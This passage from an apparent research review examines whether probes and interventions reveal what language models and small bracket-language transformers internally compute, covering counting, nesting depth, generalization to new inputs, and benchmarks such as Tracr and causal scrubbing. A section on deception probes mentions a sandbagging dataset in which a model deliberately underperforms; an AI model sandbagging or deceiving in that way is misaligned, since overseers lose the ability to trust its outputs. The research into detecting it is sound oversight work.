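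Length remains a problem. Most common words are a single token, so a list of eleven words is also eleven tokens long. Lists of random strings would separate the number of items from the number of tokens, but the accuracies in the table come only from lists of common words.

Ait Hou and colleagues trained probes on lists of up to ten words and tested them on lists of 11 to 15. The average estimate stayed near 9.9 at every count, and no rounded estimate was correct. When they left out one count, such as 12, and trained on all the others, the probe was right about the omitted count more than 70% of the time. The probe can fill a gap between known counts but can't continue the sequence. A probe that reads length rather than the model's own count could fail in the same way.

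### Does the wrong answer respond to the count?

Ait Hou and colleagues' attempts to repair the errors give little evidence that the answer depends on the readable count. Like the reversal that fixed 84 answers and broke 182, gradually changing a late MLP's output in Qwen2.5-32B helped some answers and hurt others. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 86.5% on even counts but fell from 65.3% to 58.1% on odd counts. If the MLP were blocking a correct count, turning it down should improve accuracy on both even and odd counts.

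They also tried pushing the state towards the true count. For each number, they averaged the model's states over lists of that length, then added a multiple of the difference between two averages:

new state = old state + β × (average for true count − average for model's answer)

The best settings fixed 28% to 43% of the errors on odd lengths in three models. But in Gemma-2-27B, this kind of push lowered accuracy from 100% to 35% on lists the model had counted correctly.

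The researchers pushed the state using β values of 2, 4 and 8. Suppose a list has eleven words, the model answers 12, and a probe already reads 11 from the state. With β = 4, the push should lower the probe's reading by about four, to 7. If the model now answers 11, its answer has dropped by only one, so it is responding to something related to the count, but not on the probe's scale.

Another version set the value read by the probe to the target count, which had no effect. If the target was the true count, we can learn little from this result, because the probe usually read the true count already.

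Accuracy rose to between 97% and 100% when the three models tested (Qwen2.5-32B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-2-32B) listed the items before giving a total. The models can therefore count such lists, but they may not have had the right count when they answered immediately.

### Where counting breaks down

Writing things out helps less when all the items are identical, as in the strings that Dai and Fan gave to 205 models. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the string length at which it stops getting most answers exactly right. They find it by choosing the length that best separates shorter strings, where more than half of the answers are right, from longer ones, where fewer than half are.

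Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths equal to a tenth of the capacity. Across 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on produced a median change of zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan suggest that a model can't attach a written subtotal to its place in the list when every item looks the same.

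The errors give some hints about what the models track. Past its limit, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of 47 wrong answers, so it had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the number. One leading model could count the letter "a" up to 89 with commas between the letters but only up to 19 with section signs, so its counting depended on how the items were written.

Dai and Fan then probed six open-weight models. Within the models' capacity, the best probe gave the exact count about as often as the model itself in three of them and 19 to 38 points more often in the other three. Just past that capacity, the probe's estimate from the earliest layer they tested rose by only 0.3 to 0.5 for each added item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. When rounded, these estimates were right at most 11% of the time, less often than the models' own answers.

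### Edits at the final token

Most count probes read the model's state at the final token of the prompt, where the model begins its answer. Dai and Fan changed that state along the direction their probe had found, setting it to counts across the model's whole range. In about 1,500 generations, including tests with random directions, the answer hardly ever changed. The edits weren't too small to matter, since in one model a change of 20 items moved the state by more than half the distance between two genuine count states.

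They also split the state from another run, the donor, into its component along the probe's direction and the remainder. At the last layer, copying the whole state transferred the first token of the donor's answer every time. Copying only the remainder worked just as well, while copying only the component along the probe's direction never worked. The probe's direction accounts for only 3% to 9% of the squared length of the difference between two count states, which makes this last comparison less striking.

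The answer depends instead on the part of the final state that the output layer uses to score number tokens. Copying only this part transferred the donor's answer in five of the six models, and removing it destroyed most of the answers in all six. The same happened when the models only had to copy a number or look one up. So by this stage the model has an answer ready to output, and the count that a probe can still read has no visible effect on it.

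### Edits across the items

That result alone would suggest that the models don't use the count, but Dai and Fan also edited the states at the items themselves. They replaced the part of the i-th item's state that changes along the list with the part normally found at item i + δ. With δ = 3, for example, item 20 gets the running count of item 23. If the answer relied entirely on these states, it should rise by δ.

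| Model | Layer edited | Change in answer per item | Same-sized random edit | Edit at final token only | Past the model's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 11 of 24 | 0.43 | −0.07 | −0.01 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17 of 36 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| gemma-4-26b | 14 of 30 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| muse-glimmer-30b | 12 of 52 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| qwen3.6-35b | 19 of 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
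| llama-3.3-70b | 19 of 80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In three of the six models, editing the count moves the answer part of the way toward the edited value. In the other three, the answer barely changes at any of the four depths tested, either because these models use the count at a depth between those tested or because they get the count by a route that the edit doesn't affect.

In the models that respond, the count seems to build up across the items. Attention in the middle layers copies it to the final token, where later layers turn it into an answer. A count can therefore be readable in one place and used in another. Suppose a list has 30 items and a researcher changes the count at the final token to 40 in an early layer. The middle layers then copy the count from the items, which is still 30, and the model answers 30. If the researcher changes it in the last layer instead, the change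 does nothing because the answer has already formed. Removing nesting depth from a bracket network after its attention step could give a misleading null result for the same reason.

The edits don't establish what these models count. When the items are identical, the states at items 20 and 23 differ in everything that tracks progress through the list, including length. The edited part also holds 64% to 99.9% of the variation among item states, so it is far from a single isolated number.

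### Transplanted counts

Another experiment tests whether the model carries the running count forward. Dai and Fan took the states of the last few items in one list and wrote them over the last few items of another, leaving the text unchanged. They then added new items and asked for the total. There are two possible answers:

relying on the transplanted states: donor's count + new items
counting from the text: original count + new items

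If the original list has 20 items, the donor list has 30 and the researchers add 3, the first prediction is 33 (30 + 3) and the second is 23 (20 + 3). The answer matched the first prediction exactly in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for gemma-4-26b and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. Writing a list's own states back into it changed nothing.

In gpt-oss-20b, the transplant worked only when it covered eight items and started no later than layer 8. Starting at layer 9 or transplanting four items or fewer had no effect. The count at this stage is therefore spread over several positions, so a probe or an edit at a single position would miss part of how it works.

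This experiment also partly controls for position. Some donor lists had the same number of items but different padding, which put the items at different positions in the prompt. Transplanting states from these lists left the answer unchanged, so the states must carry more than a token's position. They could still carry the length of the list.

The same kind of transplant also works on information other than counts. Dai and Fan tested gemma-4-26b on short stories in which objects swap places. After the transplant, the model placed the affected objects where the donor story had left them in 28% to 59% of answers, compared with 13% to 39% when the researchers wrote the story's own states back. It still correctly reported what the text said about the first swap, the only one that differed between the stories. When the researchers turned reasoning on and repeated the edit on stories where it had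 worked, the model went through the swaps again and got 38 of 39 locations right. So the same edited state can determine the model's immediate answer but have no effect when the model works out the answer from the text.

### Separating the count from the length

Dai and Fan mixed the target item with others to vary count and length independently, so a list of 30 might contain 8 targets or 20. Separate probes could read both numbers, with an R² of 0.70 to 0.99 for the count and 0.37 to 1.00 for the length. The two probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular. The models therefore carry information about the number of targets that isn't just a by-product of length.

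The information is much less exact than it appears from the scores on identical items. The probe's rounded estimates matched the count in only 19% to 29% of cases and came within one item in 43% to 86%. The models' own answers were right in 10% to 48% of cases, even though all the counts were well within their capacity for identical items. The probe gave the exact count more often than the model in three of the six comparisons and less often in the other three.

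Probes trained on lists of identical items also failed on the mixed lists. A probe that had found a general count of the target item should have worked there at least partly. The failure fits the suspicion that such probes read list length, although the model might also store the count differently when it has to ignore some items. Either way, a probe score from lists of identical items is a poor measure of how well a model can count one kind of item among others.

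Dai and Fan read the models' states on the mixed lists but did not edit them. The evidence that an answer depends on the count comes from lists of identical items, where count and length still rise together, and from lists short enough for the models to count. On lists too long for the models to count, shifting the count across all the items moved the answer by at most a tenth of an item per step. In gemma-4-26b, random edits of the same size now moved the answer strongly. The early layers still contain a rough count of these longer lists, but the edits give no evidence that the wrong answers depend on it.

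## Do findings hold for new inputs and retrained models?

The probes that Ait Hou and colleagues trained on lists of up to ten words never gave the right count for longer lists. A method for detecting unexpressed knowledge would face this problem constantly, because researchers have to train it where they know the right answers and use it where they don't. It would also have to work on new models, since developers keep replacing old ones. Bracket networks take little compute, so researchers can test both by generating strings with deeper nesting than any in the training data and by training hundreds of networks on the same task.

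### Different networks for the same task

In the two-layer design by Yao and colleagues, the second layer attends to the most recent unclosed bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a network doesn't have to work this way. They considered two-layer networks whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, and worked out what the second layer must do to predict perfectly at every string length.

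Their condition follows from the fact that a matched pair such as `[]` has no effect on which closing bracket may come next. Suppose the last unclosed bracket is `(` and someone inserts a thousand matched pairs after it. If each pair left even a small trace in the attention result, the traces would add up and drown out the `(`. The contributions of the two partners must therefore cancel:

weight on `[` × vector copied from `[` + weight on `]` × vector copied from `]` = 0

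The weights here are those before attention scales them to add up to 1. The equation has to hold whichever closing bracket the network has just read, so the ratio between the two weights must stay the same. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. It allows very different attention patterns, including one that gives every bracket the same weight. (The lookup in Yao and colleagues' design falls outside the proof because it also uses positions.)

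Equal weights can work if the copied vectors do the cancelling. Each combination of bracket type and nesting level gets its own direction, which an opening bracket adds and its partner subtracts. For the unfinished string `([]{()`, the sum is

(round, 1) + (square, 2) − (square, 2) + (curly, 2) + (round, 3) − (round, 3) = (round, 1) + (curly, 2)

This is the whole stack, and the MLP can pick out the deepest bracket. The networks Wen and colleagues trained with equal attention weights were more than 99% accurate.

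The network designed by Yao and colleagues keeps no record of the `(` at this point, but a linear probe could read it from the equal-weight network. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs when only one of them holds the information the probe is meant to detect.

Training might still favour one solution. To find out, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks on strings with two bracket types, nested up to four levels deep, and fewer than 28 symbols. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most didn't concentrate their attention on the last unclosed bracket. They then trained each kind of network from 40 random starting points and compared the second layer's attention on a 16-symbol string. They measured the difference between two attention patterns by summing the squared differences between their weights.

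| Networks compared | Average difference in attention |
|---|---|
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to output only type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |

The standard networks differed from one another nearly as much as random patterns do. Fixing the first layer removed most of this variation, so much of it probably comes from differences in the first layer's output.

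Other studies found more regular attention. In the harder bracket networks of Sharma and colleagues, nearly all of the second layer's attention went to the last unclosed bracket, although one of their four sentence networks could also do its lookup in a different layer. The number of bracket types may explain the contrast. The equal-weight solution needs a direction for each bracket type at each level. The networks of Wen and colleagues had 50 dimensions and would need 8 directions, but those of Sharma and colleagues had 64 dimensions and would need at least 200, so the solution wouldn't fit in its simple form.

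Networks with different attention may also be more alike than they appear. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that separately trained transformers share small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a task. For example, six language models share a one-dimensional subspace for subject–verb agreement. Such a subspace would be a good target for a method that must work on many models. But retraining from a new starting point generally puts the same quantity in a different direction, so researchers would have to fit a new probe for each model, using cases with known answers. Repairs don't always carry over either. The late-MLP change fixed far more miscounts in Qwen2.5-14B than in Gemma-2-27B.

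For most large language models, nobody outside the developer can check whether a finding holds after retraining, because no retrained copies are available. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) suggests using the Pythia and OLMo 2 model families, but acknowledges that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models.

### What "myopic" covers

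Wen and colleagues call methods "myopic" if they examine individual components in isolation, such as one attention pattern or one weight matrix. Their argument about weight matrices relies on pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. They proved that any transformer can, with high probability, be closely imitated by pruning a transformer that has random weights, four times as many layers and somewhat greater width.

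The imitation needs only some of the random network's layers. The others can pass their input on almost unchanged, and many different choices of layers work. Suppose one small transformer closes brackets correctly and another always outputs `)`. For any single weight matrix in the random network, one pruning imitates the first transformer and another imitates the second, but both leave exactly the same numbers in that matrix. Someone who inspected only that matrix couldn't tell which behaviour the pruned network had.

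The proof shows that such pairs exist, but not that training produces them. It also does not settle whether researchers can understand a network by tracing a computation through several components. Wen and colleagues say their results do not contradict such work.

The theorems don't cover probes of the residual stream. A probe reads a single state, but this state contains contributions from all the earlier layers. In the networks that the balance condition describes, the first layer is assumed to output depth, so a probe could read depth whatever the second layer's attention looks like. An irregular attention pattern is therefore no reason to expect a depth probe to fail. We also learn little from a successful depth probe about how the second layer finds the right bracket.

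Wen and colleagues measured how far networks with a fixed first layer departed from the balance condition, then tested them on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. The networks that departed further tended to be less accurate. The researchers also added a training penalty for predictions that changed when matched pairs were put in front of a string. This brought the networks closer to balance and improved their accuracy on long strings. An internal measurement can therefore help predict failures on new inputs, though in this case the researchers knew from a proof what to measure.

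### Simplified descriptions that fail on new strings

Researchers often explain a network by describing a simpler version of it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a version that matches the network on familiar strings also matches it on new ones. They trained two-layer networks with 32 dimensions on 200,000 strings from Dyck-(20, 10), then tested them on closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners:

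- Strings with a familiar pattern of opening and closing brackets but different bracket types, where accuracy was perfect.
- Strings with new patterns, where it was nearly perfect.
- More deeply nested strings from Dyck-(20, 20), where it was about 75%.

The networks seemed to work much like the design by Yao and colleagues. In the second layer, the queries and keys encoded depth in their direction and position in their length. Friedman and colleagues simplified this layer in three ways. The first used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the queries and keys vary most, and kept only the leading ones. The second replaced each query and key with the nearest of several cluster averages. The third, one-hot attention, put all the weight on the highest-scoring bracket. SVD and clustering depend on a sample of data, and the researchers used 1,000 training strings.

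With four of the 32 dimensions, the SVD version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. With eight dimensions, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The leading directions seem to capture coarse features, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but miss some of the detail the network needs on harder strings.

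A probe has the same weakness, because researchers also fit it to a sample of familiar states. If the network uses an extra direction only beyond depth 10, a probe can't learn to use that direction from shallower strings. Friedman and colleagues suspect that their networks use additional directions for deeper nesting, and they found that deeper levels were less clearly separated. Yao and colleagues' formula has a similar property. With a depth limit of 10, the codes for depths 5 and 6 are 9.5° apart and those for 10 and 11 are 6.1° apart. If the formula continued unchanged, depths 19 and 20 would be only 1.6° apart. A probe that is almost perfect up to depth 10 could therefore confuse neighbouring depths beyond it, even if the network's code continues smoothly.

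The deeper strings also produce wrong outputs with known right answers, which most bracket experiments lack. The networks closed about a quarter of the tested brackets wrongly. In some of these cases, the right bracket had the highest attention score, but too much attention went to other brackets. One-hot attention removes this interference, and it slightly raised accuracy on the deeper strings, particularly in such cases. Because the change adds no information about the answer, the improvement is fairly good evidence that the network had found the right bracket but failed to output its type. In other cases, the highest score went to a bracket two levels too high or too low, so the lookup itself had failed.

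A description can also err in the other direction. One-hot attention closely matched the original on every test set except the deeper strings, where it did better. Describing the second layer as a clean lookup would therefore have led someone to overestimate how well the network handles deep nesting.

Such failures are common. In *MapFormer* (2025), standard transformers trained on 32-symbol strings with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting also failed on longer and deeper strings.

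Friedman and colleagues found similar mismatches in networks that predict the next character of computer code. They trained these on Java functions nested up to three levels deep, then simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but not noticeably less well on more deeply nested Java, so good results on one kind of unfamiliar input don't guarantee good results on another. The gap between Java and other languages was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the function. Simplifying one head, which seemed to help copy such words, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and as low as 61% on other languages.

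### Predicting which rule a network has learned

Networks that agree on every familiar input can follow different rules on new ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of round brackets is balanced. Either of two rules gives the right answer on every training string. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the other also requires proper nesting. For example, `(())` passes both rules and `())` fails both. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as `))((`, which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, to see which rule each had learned.

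All 270 networks had at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 followed the equal-numbers rule perfectly, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 only checked whether the first symbol was an opening bracket. Most of the rest fell in between. Changing only the random starting weights or the order of the training data sometimes changed accuracy on the new strings by more than 90 percentage points.

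To predict a model's rule from its internals, Li and colleagues examined attention from the marker at the end of each familiar string. A position violates the nesting rule if the string has more closing than opening brackets up to that point. They called an attention head hierarchical if its attention separated violating from non-violating positions in at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

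Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule. The method missed 32% of the networks that followed the rule. The researchers also tested predictions on networks left out of the fit, using a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | New networks, randomly chosen | New networks, unfamiliar training settings |
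|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics about attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and other training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings gave the best predictions for networks trained with familiar settings, but were almost useless for networks trained with new ones. The internal signals still helped with new settings, though less than with familiar ones. Researchers who test a detector only on networks trained like those used to build it may overestimate how well it will work on models trained differently.

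Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the new strings. Heads that consistently attended to violations seemed to support the nesting rule, because networks with such heads followed it less after the change. "Sign-matching" heads attend to violations only if the whole string ends with too many closing brackets. Networks with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more after the change, so the heads had been hindering it.

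The reversal appeared when the researchers classified the heads by their attention on the new strings, but not when they used only familiar strings, as a real prediction would require. In that case, removing either type tended to make networks follow the nesting rule less. One reason may be that, on the new strings, a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations.

A second experiment is a simpler case of a signal that predicts how well networks perform even though they don't use it. Li and colleagues studied 79 networks that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Doesn't". Attention heads that attended to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences helped predict, with a score of 0.76, which networks would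 get sentences like the one about the dog right. Removing those heads' attention patterns changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

The prediction is weaker than it looks from some of the figures. Of the networks with such a head, 76% mostly followed the correct rule, and 85% of the networks that followed it had such a head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks followed the rule, so predicting success for every network would be right about 67% of the time. Li and colleagues call the mismatch between prediction and causation in the bracket networks "a proof of existence", not a general result.

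### Must a signal be used to count as evidence?

These findings complicate any rule that counts a signal only if the network causally uses it, partly because use depends on the input. In the bracket classifiers, the effects of the attention change on familiar strings correlated at only 0.24 with its effects on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar strings would have found little effect and might have dismissed attention patterns that strongly affect the answers to new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that other parts of the network can compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on new ones.

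An ablation may also fail to remove the signal. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer networks to output either the nesting depth of a bracket string or whether a binary string had an odd or even number of ones. Jiang removed the direction found by a probe and then trained a new probe on what was left. In a transformer trained on depth, both probes were 100% accurate.

On the odd-or-even task, the networks seem to use the signal, even though removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang kept fitting probes and removing their directions until new probes could barely detect the signal or 100 directions were gone. In most architectures, this eliminated more than three quarters of the networks' advantage over guessing, while removing random directions had almost no effect. For depth, the transformer lost 83% of its advantage when 32 of its 128 dimensions were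 removed this way, compared with 4% for random directions.

Jiang's result adds to the doubts about the null result of Sharma and colleagues. But it doesn't show that their networks use depth to choose a closing bracket, because Jiang's networks had to output depth and so had to use it.

Retrained copies of a network can also differ in how much they use a signal. Jiang trained four copies of each network from different starting points. With Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running memory instead of using attention, removing the odd-or-even signal reduced the advantage by 46% on average, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. In one copy, removing it made the signal unreadable at the tested layer but didn't make the answers worse. A finding that one network needs a readable signal may therefore not hold for another with the same architecture and training task.

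Whether the model needs to use a signal also depends on the claim. A signal the model doesn't use can still help predict its behavior on new inputs, just as a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. But the heads in these experiments predict which rule a network follows, not whether it has worked out the answer to a particular question. Claiming that a model knew there were ten apples requires evidence that it could act on the count.

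To show that a signal predicts behaviour on new inputs, researchers also need many models whose behaviour on those inputs is already known. Li and colleagues had such a set of networks, so they could show that hierarchical heads were informative. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also studied many networks, and found that geometric measures taken on familiar pictures predicted which image-recognition networks' features would work poorly for new classes of objects. Ordinary performance measures were weak predictors. For a single advanced model, there may be no comparable models whose behaviour on the relevant inputs is known.

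### Probes for truth and deception

Probes on language models have the same problems. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for predicting correct answers worked reasonably well on new datasets in the same subject area, but not consistently when researchers moved them to another area, such as from factual questions to mathematics.

A probe can fail to transfer to a new task even when the model's internal state still contains the information. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes trained on one task did much worse at recognising correct answers on another. New probes trained on the second task could still do well, so the information was readable but its relation to the internal state had changed. Researchers need correct labels for the new task to train a new probe. Without those labels, they can't tell whether a probe's low estimate means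 that the model lacks an answer or that the probe uses the wrong direction in the internal state.

Researchers may sometimes be able to choose better directions in advance. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) studied probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They split the model's activations on the training data into principal components, the directions of greatest variation, and trained probes on a few of them. With the right components, the probes did almost as well on new datasets as probes trained on those datasets.

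This need not conflict with the finding by Friedman and colleagues that discarding directions makes a description less reliable on new inputs. They kept the directions with the most variation, whereas Yoo and Skapars looked for those that carry over to new data. To choose them without using the new data, Yoo and Skapars had a language model compare the texts that activated each component most and least, and judge whether the difference reflected deception in general. This closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and the best choice of components on a dataset about insider trading, but only 25% on one about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Without labels for the new cases, a researcher would have no direct way to tell which result to expect.

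## What a fair test on bracket and counting tasks would require

Researchers who train a bracket network can decide what it has to compute, so they can build some networks that have a particular answer and others that lack it, then check whether a detection method distinguishes them. Most of the counting experiments test whether a probe finds the right count when a model gives the wrong one, but not what the probe outputs when a model has no count to find.

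### Four kinds of case

A model may or may not have the answer, and its output may be right or wrong.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the answer | Ordinary success | Hidden knowledge |
| Model lacks the answer | Lucky guess | Ordinary mistake |

Suppose a test has 100 cases of each kind, and a method must judge in each case whether the model has the answer. The table uses invented numbers to compare two useless methods with a detector that works, though imperfectly.

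| Correct verdicts | Always "yes" | "Yes" if the output is right | Genuine detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary success | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Hidden knowledge | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Lucky guess | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Ordinary mistake | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| All 400 cases | 200 | 200 | 340 |

If researchers test only cases of hidden knowledge, the method that always returns "yes" gets a perfect score and beats the genuine detector. Testing only ordinary successes and mistakes also fails, because a method can then score perfectly just by checking whether the output is correct.

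A probe that does its own counting is almost as uninformative as a method that always returns "yes", because it gives the right number whether or not the model has counted. If Ait Hou and colleagues' probes worked this way, they could have scored just as well on lists that the models had never counted.

False alarms matter even more when hidden knowledge is rare. If only 10 of 1,000 wrong answers involve hidden knowledge, the genuine detector in the table would flag 8 of those 10, along with 198 ordinary mistakes.

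With an ordinary language model, it is hard to tell whether a miscount comes from losing the count or from writing the number out wrongly. Changing the answer format can help, because errors in writing out the number should depend on the format. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan had Gemini 3.7 Flash answer in ordinary numerals, words and separated digits. Past its limit, the model was exactly 100 short in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with separated digits. It therefore seems to have lost the hundred before it wrote the answer, although it may have done so in its written reasoning.

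### Networks compiled from a program

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by writing the mechanism themselves. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer without any training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each position separately becomes an MLP, and one that selects positions and averages their contents becomes an attention head. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream, so researchers know where to find it.

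Their bracket program computes a balance for each bracket type. This balance is the depth divided by the position, as in the first layer of Yao and colleagues' design. The program accepts a string if no balance is ever negative and all are zero at the end. Lindner and colleagues call it dyck-n, but it never compares one bracket type with another, so with two or more types it recognises Shuffle-n and accepts strings such as `([)]`. A network compiled from it has a counter for each type but no variable for the stack top, so it is a good example of a network that lacks the answer to a question about the stack top.

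If Tiwari and colleagues used a program like this for their check on a compiled model, their probe had to compute the depth from the balance.

Passing a test on a compiled network shows that a method can find a variable stored about as cleanly as possible. In these networks, most weights are zero, variables never share dimensions, and attention heads either select a position or ignore it. Lindner and colleagues therefore call such tests "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". They add that some methods might rely on properties that only trained networks have, so a method that fails could still work on a trained network.

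They also tried to make the compiled networks more realistic by compressing their variables into fewer dimensions. A network that computes how often a symbol has appeared so far worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with the original 14. A compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but it no longer closely matched the original internally, so the program no longer described it exactly. The original had a separate dimension for each possible target position, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number.

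A compiled network does only what its program specifies, so researchers also have to write programs that compute an answer without outputting it. For instance, one program could count the items in a list but always output 8, while another always outputs 8 without counting. The two networks would give identical answers, but only the first would contain a count.

### Networks trained to follow a program

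Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained networks to follow known programs instead of compiling the programs into networks. They first assigned each step of a program to an attention head or MLP. During training, they copied that component's output from one input's run into another's, and penalised the network if its answer didn't change as the program's would. They added a second penalty if copying an unassigned component's output changed the answer. Without it, a network could avoid the first penalty and still do part of the calculation in unassigned components.

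The collection has 86 networks, 85 of which follow Tracr programs. In one example from Gupta and colleagues, the weights are distributed much as in an ordinary trained network. These networks are more realistic than compiled ones, but their known answers are less precise. The researchers control which component carries a variable, but not the direction in which it is stored, which is what a linear probe is used to find. The second penalty also guarantees nothing about inputs unlike those in training. If someone trained a bracket network this way on strings up to depth 10, they would not know what mechanism it used at depth 15.

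The training can also favour some detection methods over others. Gupta and colleagues compared methods for finding which parts of a network carry out its computation. A method based on interventions clearly beat one based on gradients, which measure how much the output responds to tiny changes. But the gradient method may have done poorly because the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because of the special training. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in purpose-built model organisms, where the training method affects how well the logit lens works.

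Researchers can test sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on artificial states instead of a network's. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated such states by adding up known directions, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. No SAE tested recovered the features perfectly. One type rebuilt the states well without learning the true features, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found what a network represents.

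### An early test on a bracket classifier

If the network has learned its own algorithm, researchers have to guess the algorithm and then test the guess. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this for a three-layer transformer that classified strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer was right on 99.99% of randomly generated strings.

The researchers proposed that the model checked whether the string had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and whether, reading from the right, opening brackets ever outnumbered closing ones. The second check is the mirror image of checking, from the left, that the depth never falls below zero. On this account, a first-layer attention head supplied both checks by computing the share of opening brackets between each position and the end of the string.

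Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of how a network works by replacing activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right. For example, suppose the network is classifying the balanced string `(())`. The heads that supposedly check for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets can take their input from `())(`, which also has equal numbers but is badly nested. The head that supposedly checks the nesting can take its input from `()))`, which passes that check but has too many closing brackets. The rest of the network gets random strings. If the explanation is right, the network should still classify `(())` as balanced.

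They scored each explanation on a scale where 100% is the intact network's performance and 0% is the result of shuffling the labels.

| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads check for equal numbers and one checks the nesting | 88% |
| The first two also check that the string starts with an opening bracket | 93% |
| The nesting check works position by position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate description of the first layer's attention | 84% |
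| Detailed account of both checks together | 72% |

The second row showed that the first explanation had missed a check. The researchers pointed out that they could not have detected this from the 88% alone, because strings that pass the simpler check usually pass the fuller one too.

The scale also makes the scores look better than they are. About 26% of the strings were balanced, and a rule that gave every string a 26% chance of being balanced would score about 87%. The first explanation barely beats that, and the most detailed one does much worse. The researchers later agreed they should have included this comparison. They argued that the low scores were still informative, because the scale penalizes confident mistakes heavily and the altered network remained very confident. Accuracy partly supports this. One version of the explanation scored no better than the constant rule but classified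 87% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

A higher score could also be misleading. The score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split the input to the nesting check into several parts and drew each part from a different string. They concluded that mixing the strings had only obscured signals that their explanation did not cover.

### Comparison with random networks

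*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, found apparent brain responses to the emotions in the pictures. The paper argues that methods for studying neural networks have similar problems, since many find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

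It recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, then calculating

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, an early language model, using 100 random copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing in every layer of the trained model, but they did not significantly beat probes on the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers.

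This control is especially important for bracket depth, because an untrained network may already average over the brackets. Suppose one of its attention heads gives equal weight to every position so far, and turns each `(` into a vector u and each `)` into a vector v. At position i and depth d, its output is

(u + v)/2 + (d/2i) × (u − v)

At a fixed position, only the depth d varies, so the output moves along a straight line as d changes. A linear probe could therefore read the exact depth from an untrained network. Real untrained heads don't weight positions exactly equally, which adds some noise.

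*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this test "a low bar" and also warns that causal experiments can mislead. Imagine a network that stores two copies of its input, 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. When the input is 1, deleting one copy changes nothing, so each copy looks unnecessary. But when the input is 0, setting one copy to 1 changes the output. Researchers testing whether a network uses depth should therefore insert a false depth as well as delete the true one.

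### Tools that describe activations in words

Some newer tools describe a network's activations in words, and false alarms are already a problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested one such tool on models that had each been trained on a particular word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models trained on other words. The tool's success rate on the "book" model was therefore high partly because it often produced that word anyway.

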